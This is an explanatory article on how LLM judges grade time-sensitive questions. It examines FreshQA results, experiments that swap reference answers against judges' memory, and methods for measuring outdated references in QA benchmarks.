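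Every judge's best score on FreshQA was below its worst score on HotpotQA. Badshah and Sajjad say the judges tend to mark wrong responses True on time-sensitive questions. The error rates fit that description, since the judges passed 32% of wrong responses and failed only 15% of right ones. But about four in five responses were right, so the judges still failed more right responses (887) than they passed wrong ones (479).

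Macro F1 exaggerates the gap between HotpotQA and FreshQA. About half of the HotpotQA responses were wrong, but only a fifth of the FreshQA ones, and a few errors on a small class lower macro F1 a lot. The same thing happened on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions about older facts, where the students had passed most of the responses and one judge's macro F1 fell to 0.640. On average, the judges agreed with the students on about 95% of responses for HotpotQA, 92% for TriviaQA and 82% for FreshQA. FreshQA was therefore harder to grade, but changing facts may not be the only reason. It also has many false-premise questions, and the judge's prompt didn't describe a correct reply to one.

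### The Patriots and the Dolphins

DAFE gives one example of a judge passing an outdated answer. The question was "On what date did the Patriots last play the Miami Dolphins?" and the reference answer was November 24, 2024. The response gave January 1, 2023. The judge passed it, explaining that this date was correct and "matches the information provided".

The response was stale in the sense used here. The two American football teams are in the same division and play each other twice a season, so January 1, 2023 was the right answer until they met again that September. By November 2024, they had met four more times. The judge didn't need to know this, because it only had to notice that two dates in its prompt differed.

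It is unclear why the judge failed. It may have relied on what it learned about the 2023 game in training rather than on the reference answer. Most, if not all, of the five judges had training data that ended before the November 2024 game. Or the prompt may have confused it. The instructions call the response the "Proposed Answer", but the example prompt that DAFE prints labels it "Provided Answer". A judge that mistook the "Provided Answer" for the reference would compare the response with itself and find a match. This can't have happened often, or the judges would have passed nearly everything on HotpotQA too.

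The judge's explanation is weak evidence either way. In a side test, GPT-3.5 graded the same 100 HotpotQA responses five times. Its verdicts never changed, but it often cited different facts to support the same verdict.

Mistral 7B made the opposite error on a question about which German foreign minister signed the Treaty of Versailles. The response correctly named Hermann Müller, as the reference did, but the judge failed it on the grounds that Müller was chancellor and Gustav Stresemann was the foreign minister who signed. Müller became chancellor only after signing the treaty in 1919, and Stresemann became foreign minister in 1923. The judge seems to have mixed up who held which office when, and then graded the response against its own version instead of the reference.

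Judges often do use the reference. When Badshah and Sajjad removed it from the HotpotQA prompts, four judges' macro F1 scores fell from 0.91–0.99 to 0.47–0.68. On TriviaQA, removing it changed most scores little, perhaps because the judges could already answer the questions without it. Badshah and Sajjad did not run this test on FreshQA, where the reference is more likely to differ from what a judge learned in training.

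### Two judges and a tie-breaker

Badshah and Sajjad's remedy copies a common practice among human graders, who call in a third person when two disagree:

1. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B grade the response separately, each with the question and the reference answer.
2. If they agree, their verdict is final.
3. If they disagree, GPT-3.5-turbo grades the response as well, and the majority of the three verdicts decides.

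The first two verdicts cancel out in step 3, so GPT-3.5 effectively decides alone. On HotpotQA it did so for 4.7% to 13.0% of responses, depending on the candidate. The two primary judges disagreed far more often on FreshQA, on 543 of the 1,500 responses (36.2%). The scores below are macro F1 on FreshQA.

| Responses from | Primary judges disagreed | Llama 3.1 70B alone | Mistral 7B alone | GPT-3.5 alone | With tie-breaking |
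|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 0.692 | 0.724 | 0.715 | 0.830 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.3% | 0.835 | 0.730 | 0.737 | 0.917 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.3% | 0.695 | 0.746 | 0.824 | 0.891 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.3% | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.779 | 0.936 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.7% | 0.665 | 0.723 | 0.802 | 0.880 |

The combination beat all three of its members for every candidate. Across all five question sets, the experiment needed GPT-3.5 as a tie-breaker for 1,318 of 7,500 responses, at an estimated cost of $0.59. The choice of tie-breaker doesn't seem to matter much. The score for Llama's FreshQA responses was 0.914 with a DeepSeek model and 0.917 with GPT-3.5.

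The method can't correct an error that both primary judges make, because the third judge votes only when those two disagree. Asking all three every time would not help, since two wrong votes outnumber one right vote. Tie-breaking must therefore give the same verdict as a full vote among the same three judges. But DAFE reports macro F1 of 0.88 for tie-breaking and 0.95 for a full vote on Mixtral's TriviaQA responses. If both figures came from the same set of verdicts, one of them must be wrong, so small differences between the reported scores deserve some caution.

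Llama and Mistral 7B rarely misjudged the same response. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no verdict, exactly one of them is wrong. On Mixtral's FreshQA responses, Llama made 63 errors and Mistral 7B made 53, and they disagreed 112 times. That leaves four errors, two from each judge, on two responses that both got wrong. The same calculation for all five candidates gives 21 shared errors in 1,500 responses, compared with about 50 if the judges' errors had been unrelated. Llama more often failed right answers, while Mistral 7B more often passed wrong ones.

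That is an unusually favourable case for a vote, and the result may not hold for outdated answers. Judges trained on web text from the same years have probably learned the same outdated facts. If all three had learned that the Patriots and Dolphins last played in January 2023, they could all make the same mistake. DAFE doesn't separately report how the vote did on outdated answers.

### Why FreshEval's agreement was so much higher

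FreshEval matched human raters on 96% or more of its verdicts, while the macro F1 of DAFE's single judges on FreshQA ranged from 0.61 to 0.84. Part of the gap comes from the different measures, since GPT-3.5's macro F1 of 0.779 on Mixtral's responses corresponds to 90% agreement. But agreement across the 25 judge-candidate pairs ranged from 68% to 90%, so even the best pair had lower agreement than FreshEval.

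A weaker judge model could explain Mistral 7B's result, since it is a small model and FreshEval used a version of GPT-4, but it doesn't explain DeepSeek-V3's. DeepSeek-V3 was the newest and largest of the four open models, and it did no better on FreshQA than Mistral 7B. A slightly later version of DeepSeek-V3 agreed closely with human annotators in LLMLagBench.

The prompts also differed, since FreshEval's includes detailed grading rules and worked examples. Badshah and Sajjad tested some of these differences with GPT-3.5 grading Mistral 7B's responses. Adding three examples raised macro F1 by only 2%, and asking for the reasoning before the verdict made no significant difference. Dropping the explanation altogether made verdicts less consistent, with 13% changing between repeated runs. But at least some of these tests used HotpotQA, where the judges already did well, and its examples can't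 show a judge how to treat a false premise. Examples may well help more on FreshQA.

The FreshEval and DAFE samples also contained different mixes of responses. Half of FreshEval's 100 test responses answered false-premise questions, and many of the models that Vu and colleagues tested in 2023 refused to answer or gave obviously poor answers, which are easy for a judge to mark wrong. DAFE's sample was larger and had a lower proportion of wrong responses.

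The students' marks also give reason for doubt. They passed 70.7% of GPT-3.5-turbo's FreshQA responses. Vu and colleagues gave the same model 41.4% under Relaxed evaluation in April 2023, and its knowledge was more than a year further out of date by the time of DAFE. The students also passed 81.7% of Mistral 7B's responses, more than they passed for Llama 3.1 70B, although Mistral 7B came last on each of the other four question sets. A small model without search seems unlikely to do so well on a benchmark where about half of the questions have changing answers.

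DAFE does not explain these figures. The students may have passed some outdated answers themselves. They agreed closely with one another, but all three could have read a rule in the same lenient way. If so, some of the 887 apparent false alarms would be outdated answers that the judges had rightly failed. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 70B, the two most recently released judges, had the most apparent false alarms, as one would expect if they had recognised old answers that the students let through. The overall error rates would then be too high, though the Patriots case would still be a clear mistake.

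### Newer judges

All five judges date from 2023 or 2024. Badshah and Sajjad also tried GPT-4o, but only on HotpotQA and TriviaQA. Nobody appears to have repeated the FreshQA experiment with judges from 2026.

Lee and colleagues came closest to repeating DAFE's test. Before testing what happens when a reference conflicts with a judge's memory, they had their judges grade FreshQA answers against the original references. The seven judges whose results they give in full, including GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, scored between 93.4% and 100%. Because half of the answers were right and half wrong, these scores should be compared with the balanced accuracy of DAFE's five judges together, which was about 77%.

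But their answers were much easier to grade. A language model wrote each one as a sentence around a given answer, and the wrong answers either came from another question or were invented by GPT-5 to sound plausible. Lee and colleagues kept a wrong answer only if all thirteen of their judges rated it incorrect. This would remove stale answers that were correct according to a judge's training data, such as the January 2023 game. The high scores therefore show that newer judges can compare a response with a reference, but not whether they still do so when the response agrees with their training data.

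*Asking For An Old Friend* compares an LLM judge with a legal expert on answers that models wrote in the ordinary way, though the answers were about law. Kappa between the judge and the expert was 0.733 to 0.805 when the models answered with documents retrieved from a curated collection, but 0.593 to 0.639 when they answered from memory or searched the open web, where outdated law is presumably more common. For all of DAFE's FreshQA verdicts combined, kappa works out to about 0.48. The two studies are only roughly comparable because each legal answer had four separate scores.

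None of these studies counts stale answers separately from other wrong ones. DAFE's data would be a good place to start counting them, since the students marked only 299 of the 1,500 FreshQA responses wrong. One person could probably sort those into stale answers, made-up answers and refusals within a few days, and rechecking the responses the students passed would show whether any were outdated.

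## When the reference answer contradicts what the judge remembers

The Patriots case left open whether the judge's memory or a confusing prompt was to blame. Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of memory in thirteen judges by changing the reference answer while keeping the question and prompt the same. Some judges often followed their memory instead of the reference, but mostly when the reference was plainly false. A reference that is true but newer than the judge's training seems to cause much less trouble.

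### How an old fact gets into a verdict

A language model produces a verdict as it produces any other text, by predicting the next words from its prompt and from what it learned in training. Instructing it to compare two answers gives the prompt more influence, but its training still affects the verdict. Pęzik and colleagues warn that outdated information can affect a model's output unnoticed when the model has to sort things into fixed classes, and grading is such a task.

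A judge whose training data ends in mid-2024 answers "Olaf Scholz" when asked for the German chancellor without a reference, and in this sense it believes that Scholz is chancellor. If it is then given the reference "Friedrich Merz", its memory can cause it to fail the answer "Merz", which is a false alarm, or to pass the outdated answer "Scholz". A judge could also pass only answers that match both the reference and its memory. It would then fail both answers, wrongly for "Merz" but correctly for "Scholz".

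Judges sometimes override references in ordinary grading. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a study of how models handle ambiguous questions, checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference answer was about the cast of the 2003 film. The judge ignored it and passed an answer about the characters in the story, who have no names. One error in 30 is compatible with a true error rate from almost zero to about 17%, and this error is understandable because the answer fits the more obvious reading of the question.

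In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that judges' prior beliefs also distort their ratings beyond factual questions, in persuasion, essays and debates. Ratings were inflated in 88% of the cases they analysed.

### The swapped-reference experiment

Lee and colleagues took 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google), SciQ (science exam questions) and PopQA (questions about people, places and works, from famous to obscure). They added 452 questions from the FreshQA snapshot of 18 August 2025, leaving out those with a false premise. For each question, they made a false reference answer to compare with the true one.

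For the random swaps, GPT-4o labelled each reference by type, such as person, date or quantity, and the researchers replaced it with another answer of the same type. For the plausible swaps, GPT-5 invented a mistake that a person might make. The researchers suggested, among other things, naming someone who had held the same title at a different time. One version of the paper also includes swaps that change the type of the answer, so a question about a person gets a reference that is not a person.

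GPT-4o then wrote one candidate answer around the true value and another around the false one. With two references and two candidates, each question gives four grading tasks. One example in the paper asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The true answer is the tiger Shere Khan, and the random swap replaced him with Bing Russell, an American actor.

| Reference | Candidate answer | Right verdict | Verdict from memory alone |
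|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | correct | correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | incorrect | incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | correct | incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | incorrect | correct |

The right verdict always follows the reference, however absurd it is. Lee and colleagues measure how much a judge suffers from the swap with a figure they call RPAG, which is a difference between two accuracies:

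RPAG = ACC(original) − ACC(swapped).

ACC(original) is the share of right verdicts in the first two rows, and ACC(swapped) is the share in the last two. When GPT-4o had to reason before its verdict, it got the third row wrong. It wrote that "The reference entity is incorrect" and that the answer should have been Shere Khan. If it graded the other three rows correctly, its accuracy would be 2/2 with the original reference and 1/2 with the swapped one, so RPAG would be 100 − 50 = 50 percentage points. A judge that relied only on memory would have an RPAG of 100 − 0 = 100, and one that always followed the reference would have an RPAG of 0.

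### Results on FreshQA

These are the random-swap results for nine of the judges. The last two columns split the accuracy under false references into its two halves.

| Judge | True references | False references | RPAG | False answer that matches (should pass) | True answer that doesn't match (should fail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.8% | 67.4% | 27.4 | 58.8% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.3% | 73.4% | 23.9 | 51.0% | 95.8% |
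| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.5% | 70.3% | 26.2 | 57.2% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.4% | 77.2% | 16.2 | 78.7% | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.1% | 69.7% | 28.4 | 50.8% | 88.7% |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 97.7% | 93.9% | 3.8 | 97.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 64.3% | 32.8 | 34.6% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 73.4% | 24.8 | 53.2% | 93.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.1% | 2.4 | 98.5% | 91.8% |

(Lee and colleagues seem to have subtracted before rounding, so some gaps are off by 0.1. The two halves for the Qwen reasoning version average slightly less than its reported 93.9%.)

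GPT-4o had the largest gap of the thirteen judges and GPT-5 the smallest. Nine of the judges did worst when a false answer matched a false reference. GPT-4o passed only about a third of these answers, even though the matching reference was in the prompt.

GPT-4o behaved more like the judge that requires agreement with both the reference and its own answer. It marked 94.0% of the true answers in the last column incorrect, whereas a judge that simply replaced the reference with its own answer would have passed them. On the chancellor question, a judge with this pattern would often wrongly fail "Merz" and would rarely pass "Scholz".

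The two judges with the smallest gaps made the opposite kind of error more often. When the reference was false, GPT-5 failed to mark 8.2% of the true answers "incorrect", but it misgraded only 1.5% of the false answers that matched the reference. A judge that accepts an answer it remembers over the reference would also let outdated answers pass. But some of these errors may have nothing to do with memory. The judges used a grading prompt from OpenAI with three grades, "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", and GPT-5 also failed to mark 4.9% of the random false answers "incorrect" when the reference was true. Those answers are unlikely to have matched anything it remembered, and it may have marked some of them "not attempted" because they were so far from the question.

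Judges made far fewer errors when the false reference was plausible. GPT-4.1 passed 90.3% of the FreshQA answers that matched a plausible false reference, up from 53.2% with random references. It also failed 94.9% of the true answers, so its overall accuracy against the plausible false references was 92.6%, compared with 73.4% for random swaps. GPT-5 made almost no errors, with 100% accuracy on the matching answers and 99.3% on the others. Yet the plausible references were also false, and all thirteen judges had rated the invented answers incorrect before Lee and colleagues included them. Rating a reference incorrect is therefore not enough to stop a judge from following it. How strange the reference looks also seems to matter.

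Two other comparisons fit this reading. Swaps that changed the answer's type widened the gap for most judges, and GPT-4o's accuracy on FreshQA fell from 87.8% to 43.9%. Lee and colleagues also compared famous and obscure people as false references on NQ-Open and PopQA, and every judge had a larger gap with the famous ones. In their examples, a judge can immediately reject Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, but it may have very little information about Jeong Ji-u, who is falsely named as the father of the Malaysian politician Ramkarpal Singh.

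### Size, reasoning and instructions

Larger judges did not do consistently better. On FreshQA with random swaps, the gap was 23.3 points for Qwen 2.5 7B, 24.1 for the 32B model and 16.2 for the 72B model. In the Qwen 3 family, it was 23.2 for the 4B model and 28.4 for the 30B model. Lee and colleagues suggest that a larger model may rely more on its stored knowledge, and call the failure a fundamental limitation of current judges.

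The paper's own results for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, make that conclusion look too strong. The reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B had a gap of 3.8 points, compared with 28.4 for the ordinary version, and at 4B the gap fell from 23.2 to 12.0. The benefit was smaller on SciQ, where the 4B model's gap fell only from 44.3 to 39.1. But all thirteen judges date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 is probably a better guide to the judges of late 2026 than GPT-4o is.

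Telling an ordinary model to reason had a different effect. Lee and colleagues tested four prompt changes with GPT-4o as the judge. This table gives the gap on FreshQA in percentage points.

| Prompt | Random swap | Swap that changes the type |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.8 | 43.9 |
| Told to use only the reference | 21.5 | 33.0 |
| Told to reason first | 35.0 | 59.4 |
| Majority of five verdicts | 33.6 | 47.0 |
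| Reasoning and majority of five | 39.6 | 79.2 |

The second prompt warns that the reference may differ from the judge's own knowledge and forbids outside knowledge or personal beliefs. It was the only change that helped on FreshQA, and it removed about a third of the gap for random swaps. The grading prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of cheaper alternatives to LLM judges, has a similar instruction, "Do not rely on external knowledge", but also lets the judge write out its thoughts before the verdict. Lee and colleagues tested the instruction and the reasoning separately, so they didn't measure how well the two work together.

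A majority vote can only remove errors that vary between runs. GPT-4o seems to have rejected false references for the same reason each time, so five verdicts were no better than one. With reasoning added, accuracy was 79.2 points lower with type-changing swaps than with the original references, so at most about one verdict in five was right with the swaps.

To find out why reasoning hurt, Lee and colleagues read 100 of GPT-4o's explanations, 50 for each kind of swap. In all of them, the judge used its own knowledge to overrule the reference, as in the Mowgli example. The sample included only cases where reasoning had turned a right verdict wrong, so it explains these errors but doesn't show how common they were. On PopQA, reasoning actually helped with random swaps, reducing the gap from 27.1 points to 15.7.

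The study doesn't settle why reasoning helps when a model has been trained for it but often hurts when a prompt demands it. The prompt limited GPT-4o to five short points, which may have been enough to identify the reference as false but not enough to take into account that this was irrelevant to grading. A model that reasons at length has more room to return to its instructions. Newer models may also be better at following instructions, whether or not they reason.

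### Questions whose answers change quickly

FreshQA labels its questions by how fast their answers change, so Lee and colleagues could compare the gaps for never-changing, slow-changing and fast-changing questions. Averaged across random and type-changing swaps, the gaps were smallest on fast-changing questions and tended to be larger on stable facts. They attribute this to judges having weaker beliefs about things that change often, which makes them more likely to follow the reference.

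That would help with grading outdated answers, because the judge would most easily accept the references most likely to be newer than its memory. But research on models that answer questions suggests the opposite. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave models passages that contradicted what they had learned about facts that never change, facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. They measured how much a model's answers varied in meaning without a passage, and how far the passage then shifted its answers. Models were less certain about changing facts, but passages also shifted their answers about those facts less. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper that reviews this work, calls the result counter-intuitive, since the facts that never change were the easiest to overwrite.

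Both findings can be true because the tasks differ. A model answering a question has to adopt the value in the passage, perhaps over several older values it has also learned, while a judge can just compare two strings without changing its beliefs. Still, *DYNAMICQA* gives reason to doubt that weak beliefs alone explain the small gaps.

The kind of question may also matter. Lee and colleagues point out that PopQA's questions mostly begin with "who" and still make sense after a swap, whereas a swapped science answer often reads as nonsense. GPT-4o's gap with random swaps was 27.1 points on PopQA and 48.7 on SciQ. Fast-changing questions may resemble those in PopQA. If the reference gives an unfamiliar title as the latest winner of the Spiel des Jahres, a judge can't rule it out, because the game may have won after the judge's training ended. That reasoning doesn't apply to Bing Russell in *The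 Jungle Book*, where the correct answer can't have changed. Because award winners do change, a judge might accept a new name even if it would confidently name the winner from two years ago.

The small gaps don't necessarily conflict with DAFE, in which every judge did worse on FreshQA than on HotpotQA. RPAG measures how much a judge's accuracy falls when a false reference replaces a true one, while DAFE's judges graded against the benchmark's own references. Time-sensitive questions can be hard to grade for reasons that have little to do with memory, such as long responses, side claims and false premises. In the random-swap setting, which had simpler answers and no false premises, Lee and colleagues' judges all scored at least 93% on FreshQA with true references. This makes memory less likely to have caused most of the errors in DAFE, though it may well have caused the one about the Patriots.

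### False references and newer ones

None of the swaps exactly reproduces the chancellor problem. A swapped reference is false at the date of the question, whereas Merz is a true answer that became true after the judge was trained. The closest match is another condition in the same study. Lee and colleagues asked each judge the questions without a reference, selected the ones where its answer differed from the true reference, and used that answer as the swapped reference.

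In this condition, the original reference contradicts the judge's memory and the swapped one agrees with it. If a judge remembers Scholz as Germany's chancellor, for example, the original reference is Merz and the swapped one is Scholz. On NQ-Open, the gap between the two references was close to zero for all thirteen judges. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that conflict with memory causes the failures, since they disappear when the swapped reference agrees with the judge's memory.

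But the same result fits poorly with their explanation, because on these questions the judge's memory conflicts with the original reference instead of the swapped one. A judge that relied on its memory would grade every answer incorrectly with the original reference and correctly with the swapped one, for an RPAG of −100. Even a judge that just failed every answer contradicting its memory would score about −50. A gap near zero means the judges did about as well with references that contradicted their memory as with references that matched it.

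The gap could also be small when a judge's accuracy is low with both references. In one of the paper's examples, the reference is "separationism" and GPT-4o's own answer is "secularism". A judge that treats the two as the same would pass answers it should fail under either reference, and the gap would still be zero. The absolute accuracies therefore matter, and the appendix can be used to check one of them for FreshQA, at least roughly. It gives the number of questions on which each judge's own answer differed from the true reference, and each judge's accuracy on true answers graded against true references, though for several judges these figures appear to be in the wrong columns. The counts below use the order that reproduces the accuracies in the main results.

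| Judge | Questions where its own answer differed | True answers it failed, out of 452 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 241 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 200 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 157 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 151 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 115 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 108 | 14 |

GPT-4o's own answer disagreed with the true reference on 200 questions, but as a judge it marked only 11 true answers wrong in the whole set. Even if all 11 were among those 200 questions, it accepted 94.5% of the true answers that contradicted its own. When the reference was a random false answer, it accepted 34.6% of the answers that matched it. The thirteen judges together disagreed with the true reference 1,972 times and marked 35 true answers wrong, so they accepted at least 98% of the true answers they had not given themselves.

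Many of these disagreements must come from old knowledge, because the GPT-4o version in the study came out in August 2024, a year before the FreshQA snapshot. Others may be differences in wording or guesses about obscure facts, where the judge would easily switch to the reference answer. The bound is therefore weaker evidence about strongly learned answers, such as who leads a large country. The result for famous names also calls for some caution here, because the training data of a judge trained before May 2025 probably includes a good deal about Merz as an opposition politician.

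The evidence is weaker for the other error, passing the stale answer. The condition does include the right test, since one of its four pairings sets the judge's own answer against the true reference. If judges were highly accurate with the swapped references, the near-zero gap on NQ-Open suggests that they usually marked their own answer wrong in that pairing. But NQ-Open is mostly about older facts, so few of the wrong answers would have been stale. The test from two FreshQA snapshots would measure this error directly if the experimenter first asked each judge the questions without a reference and separately counted those where it gave the old answer.

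Lee and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their swaps are artificial. They reply that a controlled conflict needs an artificial reference, and that a judge should follow its reference regardless. On this view, a judge that marks "Bing Russell" wrong when the reference is also "Bing Russell" has failed, however odd the example. This is a convincing argument about following instructions, especially for the prompt that explicitly forbids outside knowledge. However, the 32.8-point gap is not an estimate of how often judges go wrong in practice, where most references are true.

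A judge is sometimes right to override the reference. In *Locomo-Plus* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of conversational agents, two human annotators marked an answer wrong that the LLM judge marked correct. The reference had given the weekday of an event inconsistently. The judge checked the conversation, found that the event took place on a Saturday, and explained the error in the reference. GPT-4o, by contrast, had only its memory to rely on when it overruled the reference about Mowgli. Judges can also err by trusting a faulty source too much, a risk that *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) examines using dated records of which documents have replaced others.

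## When the reference answer itself is out of date

If a fact changes and the reference answer doesn't, a judge that follows its instructions will mark the right answer wrong. *When Benchmarks Age*, by Jiang, Chang and colleagues, gives the example "What is the most populated country in the world?" The reference answer in SelfAware, a 2023 benchmark, is China, but newer models correctly answer India. If correctness means agreement with the reference, as Lee and colleagues assume, a judge that rejects India has made no mistake. GPT-5 almost always followed plausible false references, so it would probably reject India too.

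A new benchmark can contain old answers. SelfAware took questions from earlier sets such as SQuAD and TriviaQA, so its release date does not reliably indicate when anyone last checked its reference answers.

### Finding the outdated references

Jiang and colleagues examined five benchmarks: TriviaQA; Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open; BoolQ, which pairs each yes-or-no question with a passage; TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods; and SelfAware, which tests whether they recognise what they don't know. They tested eight models from July 2023 to September 2024, most of them small and open.

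1. Qwen2.5-14B picked out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a checkable answer that can change. It classified each question three times, and the majority decided.
2. On 18 and 19 July 2025, the researchers looked up the current answers. They searched Wikipedia first, and GPT-4o-mini extracted the answer. If Wikipedia didn't have it, Qwen2.5-14B split the question into two to four smaller ones, searched Google, and decided whether it had enough evidence or should search again, up to 15 times.
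3. The eight models answered the questions. An LLM judge then compared each model's answer with the reference and with the current answer, deciding each time whether the two stated the same fact.

Wikipedia supplied only 22.3% of the current answers, so most of them depended on the longer Google procedure.

### Three measures

For question i, r_i is the reference answer, a_i is the current answer found by the search, and c_i is the model's answer. N is the number of time-sensitive questions, and 1[...] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

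The Dataset Drift Score is the share of references that differ from the current answer:

DDS = (1/N) Σ 1[r_i ≠ a_i].

The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the current answer but doesn't match the reference:

EMR = (1/N) Σ 1[c_i = a_i and c_i ≠ r_i].

The Temporal Alignment Gap is the model's accuracy against current answers minus its accuracy against the references:

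TAG = (1/N) Σ 1[c_i = a_i] − (1/N) Σ 1[c_i = r_i].

Suppose a model answers ten time-sensitive questions as follows.

| Questions | Reference | Model's answer | Graded against the reference | Graded against the current answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | current | current | correct | correct |
| 2 | current | wrong | incorrect | incorrect |
| 2 | outdated | current | incorrect | correct |
| 1 | outdated | same outdated answer | correct | incorrect |
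| 1 | outdated | wrong in another way | incorrect | incorrect |

Four references are outdated, so DDS is 40%. The model loses credit for two current answers, so EMR is 20%. Its accuracy is 60% against current answers and 50% against the references, which makes TAG +10 percentage points.

TAG is smaller than EMR here because the model also gains credit for one outdated answer. If it had gained credit for two, TAG would be zero even though four of the ten grades were wrong. EMR cannot exceed DDS, and a model that knew every current answer would reach that limit. A 2026 model with a search tool would probably come much closer to it than the eight models in the study did.

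### Results

The last column gives the range across the eight models.

| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive questions | DDS as published | EMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 251 (2.2%) | 37.1% | 9.2–19.9% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 450 (13.8%) | 63.8% | 7.6–17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 798 (10.2%) | 24.2% | 9.5–24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 160 (19.6%) | 36.9% | 8.1–23.1% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 276 (11.2%) | 28.3% | 10.5–22.5% |

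The drift scores (DDS) for BoolQ and Natural Questions don't fit the paper's other results. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini matched only the current answer 192 times and only the reference 88 times. The two answers must differ on all 280 questions, so DDS should be at least 35.1%. On BoolQ, the same model matched both answers on 273 of 450 questions, so at most 39.3% could have drifted. The true BoolQ figure is probably near 30%. When the reference and current answers to a yes-or-no question are opposites, a model's answer must match one of them, so the eight models' results imply a DDS of 26% to 30%.

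Both published scores match, to two decimals, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy against current answers on the same benchmarks. Someone probably copied them from the wrong row. The correction matters because the paper's headline figure is BoolQ's 63.78%, and its suggestion that older benchmarks have drifted more relies heavily on that number. Without it, age explains little of the drift, since TruthfulQA's drift score is almost the same as TriviaQA's, though TriviaQA is five years older.

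TAG was positive in 28 of the 40 model-benchmark pairs, so models usually agreed more with current facts than with the references. The 12 exceptions all involved Llama models. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, Llama 3.1 8B outscored Qwen2.5-14B by 70.0% to 59.1% against the references, but trailed it by 57.6% to 63.8% against current answers. Outdated references can therefore reverse the ranking of two models, at least on the questions they affect. Llama may have learned older facts, or its training data may have included BoolQ's own answers.

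In that comparison, the models received only the questions. When they also received BoolQ's passages, all eight gaps were negative, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from +4.4 to −14.9 points. Jiang and colleagues conclude that outdated passages make models more likely to give outdated answers. But BoolQ was created as a reading test, where an answer that follows an outdated passage is arguably right.

A peer reviewer of *When Benchmarks Age* objected that outdated answers affect few questions overall. Multiplying the published drift scores by the share of time-sensitive questions gives 0.8% of TriviaQA, 7.2% of TruthfulQA and 8.8% of BoolQ (about 4% with the corrected score). The researchers replied that their measures are meant for time-sensitive questions, where the harm occurs. The reviewer's calculation is more useful for comparing total scores. Grading GPT-4o-mini against current answers would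 raise its total by about 0.2 points on TriviaQA but 3.1 on TruthfulQA, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

### Errors in the measurement

Language models did most of the question selection, fact-finding and answer comparison, so their mistakes affect all three measures. The researchers checked each stage on a sample. On 150 questions, the selection step found every time-sensitive one, but its F1 score of 0.909 means about one in six of the questions it selected weren't time-sensitive. The judge's comparisons were 97% accurate.

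Retrieval was the weakest stage. Annotators accepted 89.52% of 105 retrieved answers, with only moderate agreement (a kappa of about 0.6). A retrieval error can raise the drift score by making a good reference look outdated, or lower it by making an outdated reference look current. If the remaining 10.5% of answers were wrong, the score could be off by up to 10.5 points in either direction, so SelfAware's true score could be anywhere from about 18% to 39%, compared with the measured 28.3%.

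The second error is a particular risk because the prompt used to decide when to stop searching instructs the model to accept evidence that gives a reasonable answer even if it is "not the most recent", and to reject old evidence only if it is more than a decade out of date without saying so. How strict the human check was is also unclear. The main text describes it as checking whether answers reflected the evidence found, and the appendix as checking whether they were factually correct. An answer taken faithfully from an outdated web page would pass only the first check.

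GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B also helped find the current answers that the researchers then tested them against. GPT-4o-mini had the highest accuracy against those answers on all five benchmarks, and Qwen2.5-14B came second on four. They may be better models, but if either made a mistake during retrieval and repeated it in the test, the mistake would count as current knowledge.

A mismatch between a reference answer and current information doesn't prove that the reference was ever right. In their reply to the reviewer of *When Benchmarks Age*, the researchers cite a BoolQ question on whether viewers have to pay to use ITV Hub, a British streaming service. The reference answer is yes, and the passage describes a paid subscription without adverts. The researchers say viewers can now watch free with adverts or pay to avoid them. That looks like the same arrangement, so the reference may have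 been wrong from the start.

### Refreshing the references

A benchmark can continue to test current knowledge only if its answers are updated. FreshQA's maintainers update them by hand, while Wang and colleagues automated the process for LiveSearch. LiveSearch stores each day's answers in a dated file that later updates never change, and each evaluation must specify which date's answers it uses. If an answer is missing, the evaluation stops instead of using an older one.

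This works because LiveSearch's financial data service returns structured, dated records. Most general questions would need a web search like the one in *When Benchmarks Age*, which cost $49.53 for the 798 time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions, or about six cents each. Roughly one in ten answers was wrong, so such a search is not reliable enough to replace references automatically. It could still save work if people checked only the answers that seemed to have changed, although they would miss cases where the search found the same outdated value as the reference.

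A reference answer usually needs more than one update. For example, a reference answer in Natural Questions gives Beijing as the host of the next Winter Olympics. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) corrected this to Milan, but Milan hosted the Games in February 2026, so the correction is now outdated too.

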